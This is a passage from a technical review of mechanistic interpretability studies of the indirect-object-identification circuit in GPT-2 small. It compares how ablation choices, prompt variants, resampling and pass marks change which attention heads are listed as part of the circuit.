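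The value of λ equivalent to mean ablation also varies between pairs of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this value for each pair and found a median very close to 0 for both heads 9.6 and 9.9. But it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9. The responses of most later heads level off somewhere beyond −1, so the same mean ablation can trigger quite different amounts of compensation on different prompts.

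Replacing a head's output with zeros can add repair that has little to do with the task. Rushing and Nanda measured how often the final layer norm amplified the remaining logits on the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most. It did so on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with outputs from unrelated text. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the layer norm scale unusually strongly for head 11.3, but all three replacements had similar effects for another head in the same layer.

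Rushing and Nanda did not run this comparison on IOI, and Ahmad and colleagues placed only mean ablation on their scale for IOI. The 5% drop has therefore been shown only for replacing head outputs with averages over three-name prompts. Repeating the ablation of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with zeros and with outputs from other IOI prompts would show whether the same eight heads pass the 2% cut-off.

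### Do backup heads belong in the circuit?

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads to meet their completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after losing the same heads. Researchers often ask what happens if they remove a component, and a circuit with no backup heads would lead them to the wrong answer. For example, anyone trying to stop the model from doing IOI by deleting its name movers would need to know about the backups.

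The argument for leaving out backup heads is that the circuit should include only the heads GPT-2 small uses to get from "Mary and John" to "Mary" in a normal run. Ablation may put the model in a state that no prompt ever produces, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair could be an uninteresting side effect of this. The 13-head circuit described earlier has no backup heads and still scores close to the full model, although this is partly because its errors cancel out.

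The completeness criterion also has no obvious stopping point. Once the backup heads are on the list, the criterion covers cases in which they too are removed, so any head that compensates for them would also belong on it. The published circuit failed the greedy version of the completeness test, so this process was left unfinished.

The graded experiment weakens the assumption that backup heads act only after damage, since several of them seem to respond to the name movers in the intact model as well. But a head can respond to the name movers without contributing to the choice between the two names. If a head had $b$ = 0.127 and γ = −0.127, its contribution at λ = 1 would be zero. It would still be sensitive to the name movers in the undamaged model, but replacing its output in a normal run would not change that choice.

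A description of the undamaged computation must include the negative heads to match the model's actual predictions, because these heads lower the correct name's logit in normal runs. Unlike the other backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7 have the same outputs with or without the name movers. Whether they belong in the description depends on how much they contribute to the normal run, which was not the experiment's criterion for listing them.

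## How prompts, samples and the pass mark change the list

Two studies can use the same replacement value, unit of ablation, score and search algorithm and still list different heads. The difference may come from the IOI prompts, the sample drawn from the same prompts, or the cutoff for what counts as part of the circuit.

### Prompts that repeat both names

In the published account, GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and suppresses it. This method shouldn't work if both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested two prompt variants in which both do. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object again in the middle, as in "went to the store, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". TripleIO prompts add a third mention ("Mary sat on a bench"). They scored the full model and the published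 circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching to build a new circuit for each variant.

| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Published circuit as a share of the full model | 90% | 129% | 259% |
| New circuit's logit difference | | 1.621 | 0.974 |
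| New circuit as a share of the full model | | 77% | 79% |
| Heads in the variant's own circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the variant's own circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |

The new circuits have the same 26 heads as the published one. Each extra mention of "Mary" adds only ten edges, which carry information from that mention to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads.

The published circuit outperforms the model on these prompts because it includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". The test therefore replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages. Only "John" still registers as a repeat, and suppressing it gives the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues traced the same distortion through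 heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9.

This is good evidence that the main classes of heads carry over to the new prompts. When Nainani and colleagues measured which heads affect the logits, the name movers' queries and the S-inhibition heads' values, the strongest heads were already on the list. The evidence is weaker for the eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found those only after ablating the name movers, and the account of the new search doesn't mention repeating that step. The new circuits also miss more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, so other heads could still contribute.

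### Circuits that fail on a different wording

An automated search gave a less reassuring result. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of IOI, one of which ("filler") closely resembles DoubleIO. GPT-2 small handles some of them much better than others:

| Variant | What is different | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | names the indirect object first | 98.8% |
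| BABA | names the subject first | 99.6% |
| Letters | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | 99.8% |
| Passive | ends in "John was given drink by" | 94.8% |
| Filler | adds "Mary was talking on the phone" | 68.4% |
| Three people | ends in "John and Mary gave a drink to", with "Sam" as the answer | 60.8% |

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested the circuit made up of the top 5% of edges. They used 200 new prompts from the same variant and 200 from another. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the cost of using the wrong circuit is

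$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

A circuit fails to transfer if this cost is larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

They compared seven pairs of variants on GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred to the other variant's prompts. In the seventh, neither did. So even for ABBA and BABA, at least one circuit fails on the other variant's prompts, although the model is almost always right on both. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit scores higher on BABA, which also suggests that name order matters.

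Rai and colleagues compare edges, though, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that the same 26 heads are involved. Five percent of GPT-2 small's edges is about 1,600, while Nainani and colleagues count 110 in the published circuit. Two circuits with about 1,600 edges each could differ in hundreds of them and still include the same heads.

The two studies also judge transfer differently. On DoubleIO prompts, the published circuit recovers 129% of the model's logit difference and the new circuit 77%. By Rai and colleagues' rule, the published circuit would probably transfer successfully, because switching to it causes no loss. Nainani and colleagues count the same result as a failure to match the model. (The comparison is rough, because Rai and colleagues measure faithfulness from the score of an empty circuit.)

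Some of the failed transfers may also be due more to the model's mistakes than to a different mechanism. GPT-2 small gets about 40% of the three-person prompts wrong, so a search on them averages over correct and incorrect answers.

A search on mixed prompts can hide differences like these. When Rai and colleagues combined two unrelated tasks in equal parts, EAP-IG found a circuit that did about as well on each task as a circuit found on that task alone. Between 88% and 99% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. Wang and colleagues' prompts included both ABBA and BABA, so some of their 26 heads could matter mainly for one name order. Head 2.2 is a possible example, since Nainani and colleagues found that on DoubleIO prompts it attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

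### Drawing the sample again

Even if two studies use the same templates, they will usually fill them with different names and objects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change as a result. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

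$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

These are their results for IOI on GPT-2 small. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagreed.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| resample one dataset with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.67 | 11% |
| generate new datasets | 0.88 | 3% |
| paraphrase the prompts | 0.89 | 1% |

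If two circuits have 20 edges each, an index of 0.67 means they share 16 edges. An index of 0.88 means they share 18 or 19.

Resampling one dataset changes the circuit more than generating a new one. A bootstrap sample is noisier because it repeats some prompts and omits others, so it typically contains only about 63% of the original prompts, but this may not explain the whole gap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum bootstrap index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and IOI on GPT-2 small falls below it.

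Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, so it matters most for edges near the cut-off. Suppose an edge's effect has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, and the cut-off is 0.19. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean is $0.10/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, so the edge would fall below the cut-off in about 16% of samples. If the standard deviation were 0.20, it would fall below in about 31%. An edge with a mean effect of 0.40 would almost never fall below the cut-off in either case.

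Méloux and colleagues also kept the IOI data fixed and changed the search settings. Several settings gave the same 20-edge circuit, which is the reference here. The counts of shared edges were calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

| Search | Edges | Shared with the reference | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, standard settings | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 11% |
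| EAP-IG, median score across prompts | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, mean replacement values | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 12% |
| EAP-IG, separate means for each position | 21 | 18 | 0.783 | 14% |
| gradients at the original and corrupted inputs only | 19 | 16 | 0.696 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.391 | 10% |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations instead of inputs | 5 | 1 | 0.042 | 10% |

In this experiment, using one average for all positions instead of the output from a corrupted prompt made no difference to the circuit, and using a separate average for each position changed only a few edges. Changing how the search estimates gradients changed the circuit more. The errors are all between 10% and 14%, so this test can't distinguish the reference circuit from a five-edge circuit that has almost nothing in common with it.

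These circuits also have too few edges to include every published head, however accurately the search ranks edges. A head needs at least one outgoing edge to affect the prediction, so a 20-edge circuit can't have 26 working heads.

### The smallest set that switches the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the fewest heads that could carry the answer from one prompt to another. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except for which name repeats, so that the right answer was "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. For each pair, they did the following:

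1. Run the model on the "John" prompt and store every head's output at END.
2. Run it on the "Mary" prompt, but give a chosen set of heads $S$ their stored outputs at END.
3. Count a success if "John" now has a higher logit than "Mary".

The score $\mu_S$ is the share of 2,048 prompt pairs on which this succeeds. For a pass mark $\tau$, the size of the smallest sufficient set is

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

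GPT-2 small has too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so He and colleagues selected the 14 heads that individually shifted the logit difference most towards the other prompt's answer, and tested all 16,384 subsets of those. They also tested each head in the model on its own and all 10,296 pairs.

| Heads replaced | Best success rate among the 14 heads | Passes at 90% | Passes at 95% |
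|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | no | no |
| 2 | 46.6% | no | no |
| 3 | 90.5% | yes | no |
| 4 | 98.2% | yes | yes |
| 5 | 99.7% | yes | yes |
| 6 | 99.8% | yes | yes |

No single head in the model exceeded 7.3%, and no pair exceeded 46.6%, so at least three heads are needed to reach the 90% pass mark. The three that together reach it are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda detected the same three S-inhibition heads when they restored heads one at a time after a name swap.

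The result at 95% is less certain. He and colleagues did not test sets of three that include heads outside the 14, so one of those could conceivably pass. The best set of four also does not necessarily include the successful three.

The three-head set passes the 90% mark by only about ten of the 2,048 pairs, or 0.5 percentage points, so it would have failed at 91%. It might also fail at 90% on new prompts, since the standard error for a sample of this size is about 0.65 percentage points, which is larger than that margin. The result from He and colleagues is exact for these 2,048 pairs. When they treated the pairs as a population to sample from, they needed a median of about 94,000 interventions for their statistical test to confirm that three heads were enough.

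Picking the best of many sets and reporting its score on the same prompts makes false passes more likely, because the highest-scoring set tends to be one whose score was raised by chance. He and colleagues simulated this practice for GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the pass mark, some set still appeared to pass 38% of the time with 100 prompt pairs and 16% with 2,000.

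A fixed pass mark can also make a small change in a model look like a change in its circuit. In one of the other five models, the best pair of heads scored 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% at successive points late in training. With a pass mark of 95%, the circuit grew from two heads to three and later shrank back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

### Why three heads can be enough when 26 are in use

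The three heads are enough only because the rest of the model keeps running. When these heads receive outputs from the "John" prompt, they direct the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copy it into the prediction. The switch requires the name movers, but they don't have to be in the set because they are still running and respond to the new signal. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, however, ablates every head outside the circuit, so a circuit without name movers or their backups would have no known way to copy the name.

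The intervention also changes outputs only at END. Nine heads in the published circuit (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) act earlier in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads at END can read the results from S2, so replacing the nine heads' outputs at END wouldn't change that information.

Success depends on which name has the higher logit, so a head can contribute without switching the answer. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits and replacing any one of three heads cuts that lead by 1.2. Replacing one head leaves a lead of 1.8, replacing two leaves 0.6, and replacing all three puts "John" ahead by 0.6. The three heads contribute equally, but the answer switches only when all of them are replaced. Likewise, leaving out 7.3, the fourth S-inhibition head, doesn't mean that it is inactive.

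The 14 heads in the pool meet a slightly broader criterion, which is that each pushes towards the other answer when replaced alone. They include all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and five backup name movers (9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10). The other three, 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5, are not in the published circuit. The pool leaves out name mover 9.6 and the two negative name movers. The selection rule works against the negative heads because it picks heads that help the other prompt's answer.

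### Which differences come from the method

Researchers can attribute a difference between two lists to the method only if they keep the prompts the same and check that the difference is larger than resampling would produce. Haklay and colleagues did this in their study of token positions, and found that changing how they combined positions altered far more edges than changing the data did.

By this standard, the choice of gradient estimate clearly matters in Méloux and colleagues' experiment, at least for the five-edge circuit, which had an index of 0.042. The circuit from gradients at only two points is harder to judge. Its index of 0.696 is due to the method, because the data were fixed, but resampling the prompts with the same method gave an average of 0.67. If two studies reported circuits that similar, their samples alone could explain the difference.

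Some differences follow from the rules of a method and don't need a statistical test. ACDC removes the negative name movers when it is set to keep the logit difference high. The sets from He and colleagues leave out the duplicate-token heads because the intervention doesn't reach the position where those heads work.

ACDC did much worse in CircuitKIT than in Conmy and colleagues' study, but the prompts differed as well as the method, which makes the gap much harder to explain. Conmy and colleagues' nine-head result is also difficult to compare with the published list. They searched on only 50 prompts from one template, so they could have missed the other 17 heads because of the threshold, the narrower prompts or the small sample.

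Sampling is a particular concern for heads that narrowly passed or failed a cut-off, such as 9.0 and 11.9 in Wang and colleagues' minimality test, or 11.10 when Zhang and Nanda scored by probability. Repeating each search on resampled prompts and reporting how often each head appears would show whether these results are stable. Edge overlap doesn't measure this stability, because a head can lose some of its edges and stay on the list.
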